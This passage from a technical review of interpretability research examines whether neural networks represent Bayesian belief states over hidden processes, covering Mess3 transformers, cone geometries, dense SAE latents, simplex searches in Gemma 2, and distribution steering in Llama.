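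The results for recurrent networks are weaker, although linear maps recovered all five geometries from every network tested. In a simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, as in the transformers, but in one with 64 dimensions it took about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, already spread its activations more widely at 32 dimensions. A recurrent network with 256 dimensions, enough for the joint representation, was still closer to the factored prediction. The sharp collapse to 10 dimensions may depend partly on the architecture or on how training proceeds.

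### Which coin is it?

Factoring applies when several processes run together. In training data, a text may instead come from one of several alternative sources. A text that begins "Do not make" might be a Reddit comment or an instruction manual, but it is unlikely to be both. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) studies this situation. A source is ergodic if a single long enough sample shows all its statistics. A mixture of sources is nonergodic, because even a long sample from a manual never shows how people write on Reddit.

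Their simplest example is a game with two coins. Someone picks a coin in secret and flips it repeatedly, and the observer has to predict the next flip. Suppose coin A lands heads 70% of the time and coin B 40% of the time, and the two are equally likely to be picked. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule gives

P(A) = 0.7ʰ × 0.3ᵗ / (0.7ʰ × 0.3ᵗ + 0.4ʰ × 0.6ᵗ)

For the sequence heads, tails, heads, heads, the two terms are 0.1029 for coin A and 0.0384 for coin B, so the probability of coin A is 0.1029 / 0.1413, or about 0.73. It rises and falls along the way:

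| Flips so far | Probability of coin A | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| H | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| HT | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| HTH | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HTHH | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The numerator depends only on coin A. Coin B affects only the denominator, which is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same separation holds for more complicated sources.

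### How the belief geometry telescopes

A coin has no internal state, so an observer only needs to learn which coin it is. If each source is an HMM, the observer needs a belief about which source is active and, for each source, a belief about its hidden state.

Ray and colleagues combine the sources into one large HMM that contains all their hidden states but allows no moves between sources. Let w_A and w_B be the current probabilities of the two sources, and b_A and b_B the beliefs about their states. The full belief is the list (w_A b_A, w_B b_B). When a token arrives, each part is multiplied by its own source's matrix:

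(w_A b_A T_A, w_B b_B T_B)

Let s_A be the sum of the entries of b_A T_A, which is the probability that source A gave to the token, and define s_B in the same way. Dividing the whole list by its total gives a new belief of the same form, (w_A′ b_A′, w_B′ b_B′), where

b_A′ = b_A T_A / s_A

w_A′ = w_A s_A / (w_A s_A + w_B s_B)

The first line is the ordinary update for source A, as if it were the only source. The second is the coin calculation, which gives more weight to a source that predicted the token well.

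As an illustration, take two Mess3 sources with the settings from the earlier examples: x = 0.05 and α = 0.85 for source 1, and x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 for source 2. They start out equally likely, and the observer sees AA. The first A is equally probable under both, but the second has a probability of 0.67 under source 1 and 0.39 under source 2:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about its own three states | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 |
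| Probability of the source | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Entries in the full belief | 0.616, 0.008, 0.008 | 0.270, 0.049, 0.049 |

Each source contributes its usual belief triangle, scaled by the probability of that source. As the probability falls from 1 to 0, the triangle shrinks to a point, so over all possible contexts the beliefs fill a cone with the Mess3 fractal as its cross-section. The two probabilities add to 1, so one triangle grows as the other shrinks, which the researchers call telescoping.

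One test of the prediction used a four-layer transformer. Each training sequence contained 127 tokens and came from one of two Mess3 sources. Both sources used the same three tokens, so no single token could identify the source. A linear map from the activations after the third layer to the scaled beliefs explained about 98.5% of the variation on new contexts, compared with 45% for an untrained network. Both cones were visible in the map's output.

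Unlike the original Mess3 experiment, this one rules out the possibility that the fit comes from a copy of the next-token probabilities. The beliefs vary in five dimensions, since there are six hidden states, but the next-token probabilities vary in only two, so contexts that give the same next-token prediction can have quite different beliefs. As in the original experiment, the fit doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs.

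Ray and colleagues point out that a network could also store the same information in the same five dimensions without cones, by keeping both triangles at full size and recording the probability of each source separately. They derived the cones by assuming that the network updates its beliefs linearly, apart from the final division, and reads its predictions from them linearly. The good linear fit favours the cones, because a scaled belief is a product of two quantities and not a linear function of them. But the geometry emerged most cleanly when the network's weights started out small, so it may depend on how the weights are initialized.

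### Sparse sets of dense subspaces

If the cone account is right, it suggests a different kind of dictionary, in which each entry spans several dimensions and only a few entries are active at once. Ray and colleagues describe this as a set of "sparse dense subspaces". The sparsity arises because the evidence usually comes to favour one source as the context grows, and the triangles for the others shrink towards zero. If the triangles stayed full size, beliefs about an improbable source would take up as much room as beliefs about the true one, and the sparsity would disappear.

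This picture gives a reason to expect activations to be sums of vectors from small subspaces, as Engels and colleagues proposed after finding the weekday circle. In a block-sparse dictionary, the length of a block's code would mostly reflect the probability of a source, and the code's coordinates would give the belief about that source's state.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder handles such data badly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best possible dictionary under the older sum penalty. If there are enough latents and the reconstruction is nearly perfect, this dictionary needs one latent for each ray of data extending from a central point. Points arranged in a cross need four latents. A triangle full of belief states has points in almost every direction, so a larger dictionary will keep dividing it into thinner slices. When five processes run together,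 the rays spread through all ten dimensions, and a latent would stand for a combination of five beliefs.

Unlike two separate HMMs, some real sources share most of their structure and differ in only a few probabilities, and it isn't clear when a network should treat them as one source or two. There can also be infinitely many sources, as when someone draws a coin from a bag containing every possible bias. The theory then requires infinitely many cones, yet the fraction of heads and the number of flips are enough to predict later flips as well as possible. The number of subspaces in a network therefore needn't match the number of sources in its data.

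### Latents that are active too often

Some latents in sparse autoencoders are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these dense latents were flaws in the method, and some added penalties to get rid of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that these latents reflect something in the language model.

They zeroed out the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions in the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the autoencoder trained on the remaining activations learned dense latents again.

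Many dense latents have a clear role. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and one pair tracks how uncertain the model's prediction is. This information is relevant at nearly every token, so there is no reason for the model to store it sparsely.

Another group of latents is harder to reconcile with features that have fixed meanings. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had another language model classify which latent's examples each continuation resembled. For the pairs with the strongest effects, 2% to 5% of cases were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.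 The directions may temporarily store whatever the current text is about, though they could also have a general meaning that nobody has worked out.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The pairing does seem to come from the autoencoder, though the quantity each pair represents belongs to the model. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them for a quantity that goes both above and below a baseline. Dorrell proves that two are always enough for a single dimension and explains why neither is active more than half the time. The baseline with the lowest penalty is the median, which has at most half the data above it and at most half below. If a quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. The pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative values.

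Shai and colleagues suggest that belief geometries may explain some dense latents, because a belief about a process that is always running takes up its subspace at every token. Position in a sentence would fit this explanation. But nobody has shown that the dense subspaces in Gemma contain beliefs, and Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and others may span a subspace the model uses without lining up with the quantities it stores there.

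### Would concepts be perpendicular if there were room?

Shai and colleagues also say that their results invalidate an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that all concepts would be perpendicular if a network had enough dimensions. Their widest transformer had 480 dimensions but represented its beliefs in only about ten, with beliefs that give similar predictions close together, so lack of space can't explain why they overlap.

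That is a good argument if each belief counts as a concept, but there are other ways to count concepts. The five processes did get nearly perpendicular subspaces. Within one process, the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is a sum of three directions, one for each hidden state, weighted by that state's probability. Those three directions can be perpendicular even though beliefs vary in only two dimensions, because the triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is flat. On this reading, state probabilities are ordinary linear features, but they violate the assumption that features are sparse, since in Mess3 all three probabilities are above zero after every context.

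Whether extra dimensions lead to perpendicular directions also depends on the training task. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the learned directions also formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs. With 12, every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. That network had to reproduce each feature separately, so perpendicular directions helped. A network that predicts tokens has to give similar predictions for similar beliefs, and making those beliefs perpendicular would help it little.

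## The search for belief states in Gemma and Llama

In all the belief experiments described so far, researchers wrote the process that generated the data, so they had correct beliefs to test a probe against. They don't have these for ordinary text. Ray and colleagues point out that an HMM with enough hidden states can generate essentially any distribution over token sequences, so text has hidden states in at least this loose sense. But nobody knows what they are, and the text alone isn't enough to identify them, because different HMMs can produce exactly the same sequences. For example, splitting one hidden state into two identical copies gives a different HMM without changing the sequences it produces.

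In July 2025, Simplex saw no reason belief geometry shouldn't be a major part of how large models compute, and said it was working towards applications at that scale. Researchers have since looked for simplexes in a large model's activations, put known random processes in prompts, and planted a known hidden variable in training text.

### Looking for triangles among Gemma's latents

If a model represents beliefs over three hidden states, some part of its activations should fill a triangle, and a sparse autoencoder will probably cover that triangle with several latents. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used this idea to search layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, starting from a public dictionary of 16,384 latents.

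Levinson first sorted the latents into 512 or 768 clusters, so that the directions in each cluster lay close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. Levinson then ran the model on web text and calculated what each cluster's latents contributed to the activation at each token.

A small neural network then approximated these contributions as mixtures of K extreme points, the corners of a simplex. The mixture weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, like the probabilities in a distribution. Levinson tried values of K from 2 to 7 and looked for the point where adding another corner stopped reducing the error much. Levinson didn't count clusters with only two corners, because a line segment looks the same as an ordinary direction.

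Thirteen clusters, each with 4 to 26 latents, became candidates. Eleven looked like triangles and two like tetrahedra. For comparison, Levinson divided the latents into random groups of the same sizes as the real clusters. Three of these random groups passed the same geometric screening.

Levinson tested the method on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once, much like the one in the factoring experiments. The method found a separate cluster for each process, and linear regression from the clusters to the correct beliefs gave an average R² of 0.61 (where 1 is a perfect fit), with values from 0.31 to 0.89. So the method can find real belief geometries, at least partially. But these figures come from the best of many settings, and nobody can choose the best setting for Gemma in the same way because its correct beliefs are unknown.

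### The prediction test

Any data fitted with a simplex has mixture weights, so the weights don't show that the model uses a mixture. The latents in a cluster might instead tile a region, each responding to its own kind of context. Levinson's main test was whether the position inside the simplex predicts Gemma's next token better than any single latent in the cluster does.

For each cluster, Levinson chose the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most. One linear model predicted each log-probability from the mixture weights, and others predicted it from one latent at a time. The weights won on a token if they explained more of the variation than the best latent. Levinson ran this test separately on positions near the corners and positions in the interior:

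| Cluster | Latents | Tokens won near corners | Tokens won in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Eight other real clusters | 4–26 | 0–20% | 0–16% | 0.118–0.356 (seven tested) |
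| Three null clusters | 17–51 | 0–22% | 0% | 0.150–0.358 |

Three real clusters passed near the corners and four in the interior, which makes five in all because two passed both. No null cluster passed either test. (A caption in the paper mentions a null cluster that passed in the interior, but the table it belongs to shows none.)

The gains were moderate. For cluster 512_181, the weights explained 61% of the variation near the corners and 24% in the interior, compared with 54% and 16% for the best latent.

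Five of the 13 real clusters passed, and none of the three null clusters did. Levinson regards this contrast as the central result, but three null clusters are too few to make it convincing. If passing had nothing to do with whether a cluster was real, all five passes would still fall among the real clusters 29% of the time. The very small p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, add little support. They are calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent evidence, but the log-probabilities all come from the same positions in the same texts.

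The test also doesn't rule out tiling, although Levinson says it does. Suppose a cluster has three latents, and a different one is active alone in each of three equally common contexts, so there are no mixtures. Suppose also that a token has log-probabilities of −2, −3 and −4 in those contexts. The best single latent can only separate one context from the other two, which explains 75% of the variation, while the position in the triangle identifies all three contexts and explains 100%. The weights have an advantage because a position in the triangle provides two independent numbers and a latent provides one.

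This objection is weaker in the interior, where the positions lie between corners, so 512_181 and 512_504 are the most interesting clusters. A comparison with the best pair of latents would be fairer, though. Levinson also acknowledges that the 26 latents of 512_181 may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of tracking one belief. The corners of 512_181 are hard to interpret, and have tentative labels such as "content words" and "function words".

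### Steering between first and third person

Levinson also tried to move Gemma's activations from one corner to another. Language models wrote a description of each corner and judged whether the steered text matched the description of the target corner. Only clusters with at least two recognisable corners were eligible, which excluded five real clusters.

The steering scores don't separate real clusters from null ones. The best null cluster scored 0.358, higher than seven of the eight real clusters. The eighth, 768_596, scored 0.419 and was the only cluster that did well on both prediction and steering. But the other four clusters that passed a prediction test were never tested for steering, so no other cluster could have done well on both.

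The corners of 768_596 seem to represent third-person, first-person and second-person text. Grammatical person is a plausible hidden state for a language model to track, since a writer who uses "I" will probably use it again. Steering between the third-person and first-person corners worked fairly well, with scores of 0.667 and 0.429 in the two directions.

The evidence for the second-person corner is much weaker. The judging model matched only 7% of unsteered examples to the corner's description, even though 78% of near-corner positions lay there. Levinson calls this corner a phantom vertex and suggests it is a common default state.

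The results from the interior, where the model would be unsure which person the text is in, are a bigger problem for the belief interpretation. The mixture weights there explained none of the variation in the next-token predictions, while the best latent explained about 9%. At each corner, a single latent supplied at least 97% of the cluster's activation, much as in the example with three separate contexts. The automatic labels for these three latents are about code, charitable donations and conversational phrases, not grammatical person. This cluster looks more like three separate latents than a belief over three states.

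Levinson presents the results as preliminary evidence and says that confirming them would require text for which the correct position in the simplex is known. That seems right. The search found some candidates worth studying, but it covered one layer of one model and hasn't established that any of them is a belief state.

### A normal distribution in Llama's prompt

Researchers again have a known target if they put a random process in the prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689,432". The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its predicted distribution can be read directly from its next-token probabilities.

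After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the true distribution. When the researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation at a fixed mean of 500 gave another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. A probe that could distinguish means of 300 and 350 worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve, so no single direction represents the mean over its whole range.

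In another test, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. Llama's predicted mean quickly followed. Its predicted spread grew, then took about 300 tokens to return to the true value, which may reflect temporary uncertainty about the kind of list.

An ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one normal distribution would respond very differently. After n numbers from the new distribution, this observer would predict a mean of about

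(300 × 1,000 + 700n) / (1,000 + n)

With n = 300, that gives a mean of 392, and the predicted standard deviation is 196. Llama adapted much faster, but it could still be updating its beliefs in a Bayesian way, because an observer who expected occasional changes would also discount the old numbers. When Sarfati and colleagues switched back and forth between the two means several times, Llama adapted faster to later switches, so it may have been learning to expect them. Even in this simple task, the correct belief depends on which process the observer assumes.

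The researchers also tried to steer the predicted mean. Moving activations in a straight line from the average activation for 300 towards the average for 700 shifted the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Moving them along the curve mostly preserved the spread. This agrees with the results of Wurgaft and colleagues on weekdays and ages, and the comparison is uneven in the same way.

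The extra width shows that a straight line is a poor way to change the mean alone, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the line leads to unnatural activations. Someone who thought that means of 300 and 700 were equally likely would predict an average of 500 with a standard deviation of 224, and Llama itself makes wide predictions after a switch.

Mean and spread also don't combine by addition. The researchers started with the activation for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, then tried to predict the activation for any other pair of values by adding one shift for the mean and another for the spread. The predictions missed the true activations, which is evidence against describing this representation as a sum of two separate features.

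An independent reproduction, *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them* (May 2026), confirmed the curves, the response to the switch, the steering results and the failure of addition. It couldn't match the original study's accuracy in interpolating probes for intermediate means from their neighbours, even with the original code. The original study also found that the probes' directions filled fewer dimensions at the last layer than just before it, but this drop disappeared when the reproduction trained the probes with a different algorithm.

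### What kind of belief the curves show

The curves show how Llama represents the mean and spread of a distribution, but they are weak evidence of how it represents uncertainty over them. In the reproduction, the model had read 500 numbers before each measurement. With a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer would know the mean to within about 4.5. Each point on the curve therefore corresponds to near-certainty about one mean, like a corner of a belief triangle, and the uncertain states between corners are mostly missing. A more direct test of belief states would compare the activations for two lists with the same average but different lengths, which should produce different beliefs because the longer list is stronger evidence.

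The mean of a list is also a property of a single prompt, whereas the theory behind Mess3 concerns the hidden states of the process that generated the training data. The two are related because lists of random numbers are one of many sources of text a language model may be given, and inferring which list is in the prompt is part of inferring the state of the whole process. But a model could track the mean of a list without organising the rest of what it has learned about text as beliefs over hidden states.

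Dai and colleagues, who had found a record of recent tokens in their small transformer, ran a test closer to the original theory by putting long sequences from HMMs in the prompts of 12 pretrained language models. The models' predictions approached those of an ideal observer as the sequences grew longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe on 243 dimensions recovered the correct beliefs for a three-state process almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. The recovered beliefs formed a noisy version of the expected fractal.

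Such early success is probably due more to the process than to the model. The influence of an earlier state falls to 6% after ten steps, so a record of recent tokens contains most of the information in the belief.

The team also copied activations between prompts with different beliefs. In Qwen, this usually changed the predictions as expected. But for a process with slow changes and noisy tokens, replacing the entire activation had no effect in the first three layers, even though the probe could already recover the beliefs there. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe also recovered the beliefs well, but replacing the activation never had the expected effect. The team compared several approximate prediction methods and found that edits based on a short window of recent tokens steered Qwen most effectively. They concluded that language models use such approximations rather than optimal inference.

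### Ratings of stories

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate, for example, how happy or sad the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. Linear probes predicted these ratings from layer 9 activations with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes used activations from the story alone, before the model saw any question about emotions.

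Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others. Adding sadness, for instance, raised anger and lowered happiness. The distances between emotions in the model's ratings partly predicted these side effects (r = 0.65). These distances also correlated strongly with distances based on human judgments of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is (r = 0.93).

This is good evidence that the model represents a story's emotional tone in a form that affects its answers. Bigelow and colleagues describe the ratings as beliefs, but a rating of 5 out of 10 for sadness can mean that the story is mildly sad, not that the model is unsure whether it is sad. The probes' target was the model's own answers, so there is also no correct posterior to compare the ratings with. The study shows that Llama represents several concepts that people chose in advance, but not that these concepts are hidden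 states of the process that generated the text.

### Planting a hidden variable in text

So far, the only way to have both natural-looking text and a correct belief is to control how the text is written. Jerpelea (2026) observes in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* that we wouldn't need language models if we could write English down as a set of Markov models. Jerpelea therefore had Gemma 2 2B write the text and added one hidden variable to it.

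At every token, Jerpelea steered Gemma along one of eight unrelated latent directions. The active direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The steering changed Gemma's choice of words only slightly, and the text remained readable. Jerpelea removed the effects of earlier steering from Gemma's memory at each step, so each token depended only on the visible text and the current state. The usual Bayesian update therefore gives the correct belief, using each state's token probabilities from Gemma steered along that state's direction.

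Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text. A linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma and 12.5% for guessing.

Much of this success doesn't depend on learning how the states change. A control model learned from text with the same eight influences on word choice, but the state could jump to any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn. It still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original text, 0.08 below the first model. That gap is the best evidence that the first model learned the rule for moving between states. As expected, the gap vanished on the opening part of each document, before the state first changed.

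Jerpelea also asked whether the model placed the eight states themselves on a ring, which is separate from how it arranges beliefs about them. Monday's position on the weekday circle, for example, differs from the probability that today is Monday. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order, but this could have come from the model's memory of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. When the analysis used only text from before the first change, the ring no longer appeared in the two main axes of variation. A circle in the correct order still explained 38% of the variation between the states, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders is 29%, so the ring is probably real but faint.

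Jerpelea ran no interventions, so we don't know whether the model uses either the beliefs or the ring. The experiment shows that a transformer can pick up a weak hidden state among everything else that shapes a text. Because the hidden variable was artificial, the experiment doesn't show that the natural hidden states of English produce belief geometries.

Jerpelea proposes a test that would come much closer to showing this. Researchers would estimate from a model's training text how some natural variable, perhaps a syntactic one, changes from token to token, and use those dynamics to predict the variable's geometry in the model. OLMo would be suitable because its training data is public. Nobody has yet made such a prediction and confirmed it, so the main evidence that large models represent beliefs over the hidden states of text is still Levinson's few ambiguous clusters.

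## Arguments for and against belief states as the basic unit

In 2024, soon after the Mess3 result, Adam Shai listed as an open question how belief states relate to what interpretability researchers call features. At least three answers are possible, and the process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit shows how they differ. After seeing a single 1, an ideal predictor assigns probability 1/3 to "0 next" and 2/3 to "random next".

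- **Belief states replace features.** The unit is the point (1/3, 0, 2/3) itself, and interpreting the network means finding such points in its activations.
- **Belief states explain features.** The network has a feature such as "the last token was 1", and it has this feature because it narrows down the belief.
- **Belief states answer a different question.** They specify what the network has to know after a 1. Features are the parts it uses to work this out, such as the vector that an attention head copies from the last token.

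Shai gave the third answer later that year in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, an interview by Daniel Filan. He thought it would be "a mistake to claim that the belief states are the features", and described features as the computational atoms with which a network builds its belief geometry. Riechers offered the second answer as a working hypothesis, that features are concise descriptors that help point at a belief state. Smith uses "feature" in much the same sense as Shai.

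By 2025, Simplex had moved closer to the first answer. It called belief states "at least the beginning of an answer" to the question of what an ideal network with one neuron per feature would contain.

### What belief states have in their favour

Defining a belief state takes only a distribution over token sequences and the task of predicting them, while most definitions of a feature need a person to propose candidates or judge the results. Riechers's rule is to group two contexts together exactly when each possible future has the same probability after either one. The rule involves no human concepts, so it also covers variables that have no name, but nobody can carry it out for ordinary text.

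The theory also predicts shapes, including when to expect a fractal. According to Riechers, whether one appears depends on the smallest generator of the data. If the generator's current hidden state and the next token always determine its next hidden state, an observer eventually learns the state exactly and there is no fractal. The 0-1-random process and the exclusive-or process meet this condition, but Mess3 doesn't. The linear representation hypothesis does not predict any particular arrangement of directions.

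Some of the predictions concern behaviour. Simplex trained networks on flips from 29 coins, with probabilities of heads from 1/30 to 29/30, and tested them on a fair coin. Before the first flip, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 1 bit. After one head, it gives more weight to the coins biased towards heads and predicts another head with probability 0.66, which raises its expected loss on the fair coin to 1.07 bits. The loss returns to 1 bit only later. The trained networks' loss also rose before it fell. This is good evidence that they approximate Bayesian prediction, but a network could do so without storing beliefs in any particular form.

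Shai proposed a test that would connect a network's behaviour with its geometry. In the test, two processes have the same hidden structure, but one emits As and Bs and the other Xs and Ys. A network could learn each process separately or learn the structure they share. If it learns the shared structure, it should predict well on sequences that mix the two vocabularies, and the two belief geometries should line up in activation space. Otherwise, the geometries might lie in perpendicular subspaces.

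Finally, belief states give a reason for similar contexts to lie close together. The probability of any future sequence w is a linear function of the belief b, so two contexts with beliefs b and b′ differ in their predictions by

P(w | b) − P(w | b′) = (b − b′) · v_w

where v_w depends only on w. In Mess3, at the original settings, a difference of 0.1 in the probability of state A changes the probability that the next token is an A by 0.066. The same reasoning might explain the order of the weekday circle. If texts that mention Monday and Tuesday tend to continue in similar ways, the beliefs they produce should also be similar. But Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder learned a circle of months without predicting any future text, so prediction can't be the only cause of such shapes.

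Few critics seem to have addressed belief states directly. Some objections come from general arguments about interpretability, and others start from points that Shai, Riechers and their colleagues concede. The objections about movable corners, the choice of factors and later training are reconstructions.

### What a network knows and how it computes

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical structure in the activations, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. In one example, a model's two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as independent. The curve appears in the activations, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a feature of the model.

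The argument was not made about belief states, but it applies to any unit that researchers derive from the data. Belief states are less vulnerable to it than most patterns, because a network that predicts well must use the information in them somehow. Another example is a greater problem for them. In it, an MLP with ten neurons approximates x², and the next layer reads only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations. The other nine directions are by-products. A theory could correctly predict that the MLP must output x² without explaining any of the ten neurons.

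Shai accepts the general point. When Filan asked why the fractal was linear, Shai replied that the theory predicts that the belief structure should be present, but not how or where. The best answer to the objection so far is the work of Piotrowski and colleagues, who added the limits of attention to the theory to predict attention patterns and the need for a second head. They had to include the architecture because Bayes' rule alone gives no reason to expect a second head. Their success therefore supports Shai's view that belief states set the target and features are the means of reaching it.

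Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest choosing the units that make the diagram of the model's computation simplest, with the fewest connections. Researchers could apply this to the small Mess3 transformers by comparing a diagram drawn with belief subspaces to one drawn with neurons or dictionary directions.

### Other layouts for the same information

Ray and colleagues concede in a footnote that a network could store the information in a belief in many other ways. Their game with two coins, one of which lands heads 70% of the time and the other 40%, gives a simple case. A network could store the probability of coin A, or it could store the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two coins' probabilities. It could also just count heads and tails:

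| Flips so far | Probability of coin A | Log-odds of coin A | Heads, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| H | 0.64 | 0.56 | 1, 0 |
| HT | 0.47 | −0.13 | 1, 1 |
| HTH | 0.60 | 0.43 | 2, 1 |
| HTHH | 0.73 | 0.99 | 3, 1 |

The probability and the log-odds are each enough for perfect prediction. The log-odds are easier to update, since each coin flip that lands heads adds 0.56 and each that lands tails subtracts 0.69, and attention heads also add up contributions. But the two scales have different geometries. Moving from a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 covers the same distance in log-odds as moving from 0.90 to 0.96, but almost four times the distance in probability.

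Ray and colleagues respond that their linearity assumptions predict the geometry, and that this prediction could have failed but fitted well. This is a fair defence for the middle of that network. At the final layer of the Mess3 transformer, however, the directions that steered the output gave a distorted triangle, so the best layout may change from one layer to the next.

The linear layout is thus a separate hypothesis about how networks store beliefs. It has good support in small networks, but researchers can't assume it holds in a new one. Even for a bag with infinitely many kinds of coin, Ray and colleagues leave open whether a model would store the belief or compute it from running counts.

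### Many generators for one process

As Shai told Filan, infinitely many HMMs can generate the same data, so the data don't determine the hidden states. If a belief is a distribution over hidden states, it is therefore unclear which beliefs a network should have.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai reply in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) that the geometry depends on the process, not the generator. The data determine a distribution over futures for every context. Suppose the distribution after context A is a mixture of 30% of the distribution after context B and 70% of the distribution after context C. In any generator without redundant dimensions, the belief after A must then be the same mixture of the beliefs after B and C. All such generators therefore produce the same arrangement of beliefs, up to a linear map that may rotate or stretch it.

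A redundant generator is not a problem either. If we replace coin B with two identical copies, the belief gains a dimension for how B's probability is split between them. This split does not affect any future flip, so we can remove the dimension and recover the original segment.

The reply works for the shape but not for the corners, which are the hidden states. In Mess3, we can construct a second three-state HMM whose states lie slightly outside the original triangle, at (1.1, −0.05, −0.05), (−0.05, 1.1, −0.05) and (−0.05, −0.05, 1.1). Their negative coordinates mean they aren't probabilities over the original states. They are still valid states of a new HMM, because every token moves each of them to a point inside the original triangle, and every such point is a mixture of the new corners. The two HMMs emit the same sequences with the same probabilities, but certainty about state A in the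 first corresponds to an uncertain belief in the second, with about 91% on one state and 4% on each of the others.

A linear probe would recover either set of beliefs equally well, and no amount of data could show which set is correct. This matters little to someone who wants a unit that doesn't depend on human labels, since the point in the geometry is still well defined. But "the probability of state A" is only one of several possible readings of that point, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to interpret a triangle in a large model by naming its corners.

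### Beliefs that fill a disk

Some processes have a small generator that isn't an HMM. The hidden states of an HMM are mutually exclusive, which is why its beliefs lie in a simplex with one corner for each state. Riechers and colleagues study a wider class of generators. A belief is still a vector, and each token has a matrix that updates it, but the matrices may contain negative numbers and the vector need not be a list of probabilities. The only requirement is that the predicted probabilities of sequences are never negative and add up to 1. The class includes quantum systems, and generators beyond those are called post-quantum.

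In the Bloch Walk, which needs just one quantum bit, a belief is a point (x, z) in a disk of radius 1. We can work out the rules from the settings in the paper. The probabilities of the four tokens are

P(0) = (1 + 0.275z)/4

P(1) = (1 − 0.275z)/4

P(2) = (1 + 0.275x)/4

P(3) = (1 − 0.275x)/4

and a 0 changes the belief to

z′ = (z + 0.275)/(1 + 0.275z)

x′ = −0.962x/(1 + 0.275z)

The other tokens have similar rules. An observer starts at the centre, where x and z are both 0. One 0 raises z to 0.275, and a second raises it to 0.511, so repeated 0s make another 0 more likely. If a 2 follows the first 0 instead, x becomes 0.275 and z falls to −0.264. The earlier 0 now makes another 0 slightly less likely.

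An HMM needs infinitely many states to generate this process exactly. Beliefs of complete certainty lie on the rim of the disk, which has infinitely many points, but the belief space of an HMM with finitely many states has only finitely many corners. A polygon drawn around the disk would have corners outside it, and these would lead to impossible predictions. At x = 0 and z = 1.2, for example, the fifth 1 in a row would have a negative probability.

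Riechers and colleagues also used the Moon process, which no finite HMM or finite quantum system can generate but a three-dimensional post-quantum generator can. They trained transformers and recurrent networks on Mess3 and both of these processes, then fitted linear maps from the activations to the beliefs. As a comparison, they fitted maps to the beliefs of a classical approximation that remembers only the last three tokens. They measured how well the angles between beliefs survived, with 1 as a perfect score. The table gives the results for transformers and LSTMs:

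| Process | Smallest generator | Fit to its beliefs | Fit to the classical approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Three-state HMM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One quantum bit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Post-quantum, three dimensions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The fit was poor in untrained networks. For the Bloch Walk, the fit to the quantum beliefs improved rapidly during training, while the fit to the classical approximation stayed poor.

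These results count against the idea that networks store only the last three tokens. They don't rule out other classical approximations, such as an HMM with a few dozen states. The Bloch Walk has the same weakness as Mess3, since the four formulas show that its next-token probabilities determine x and z exactly.

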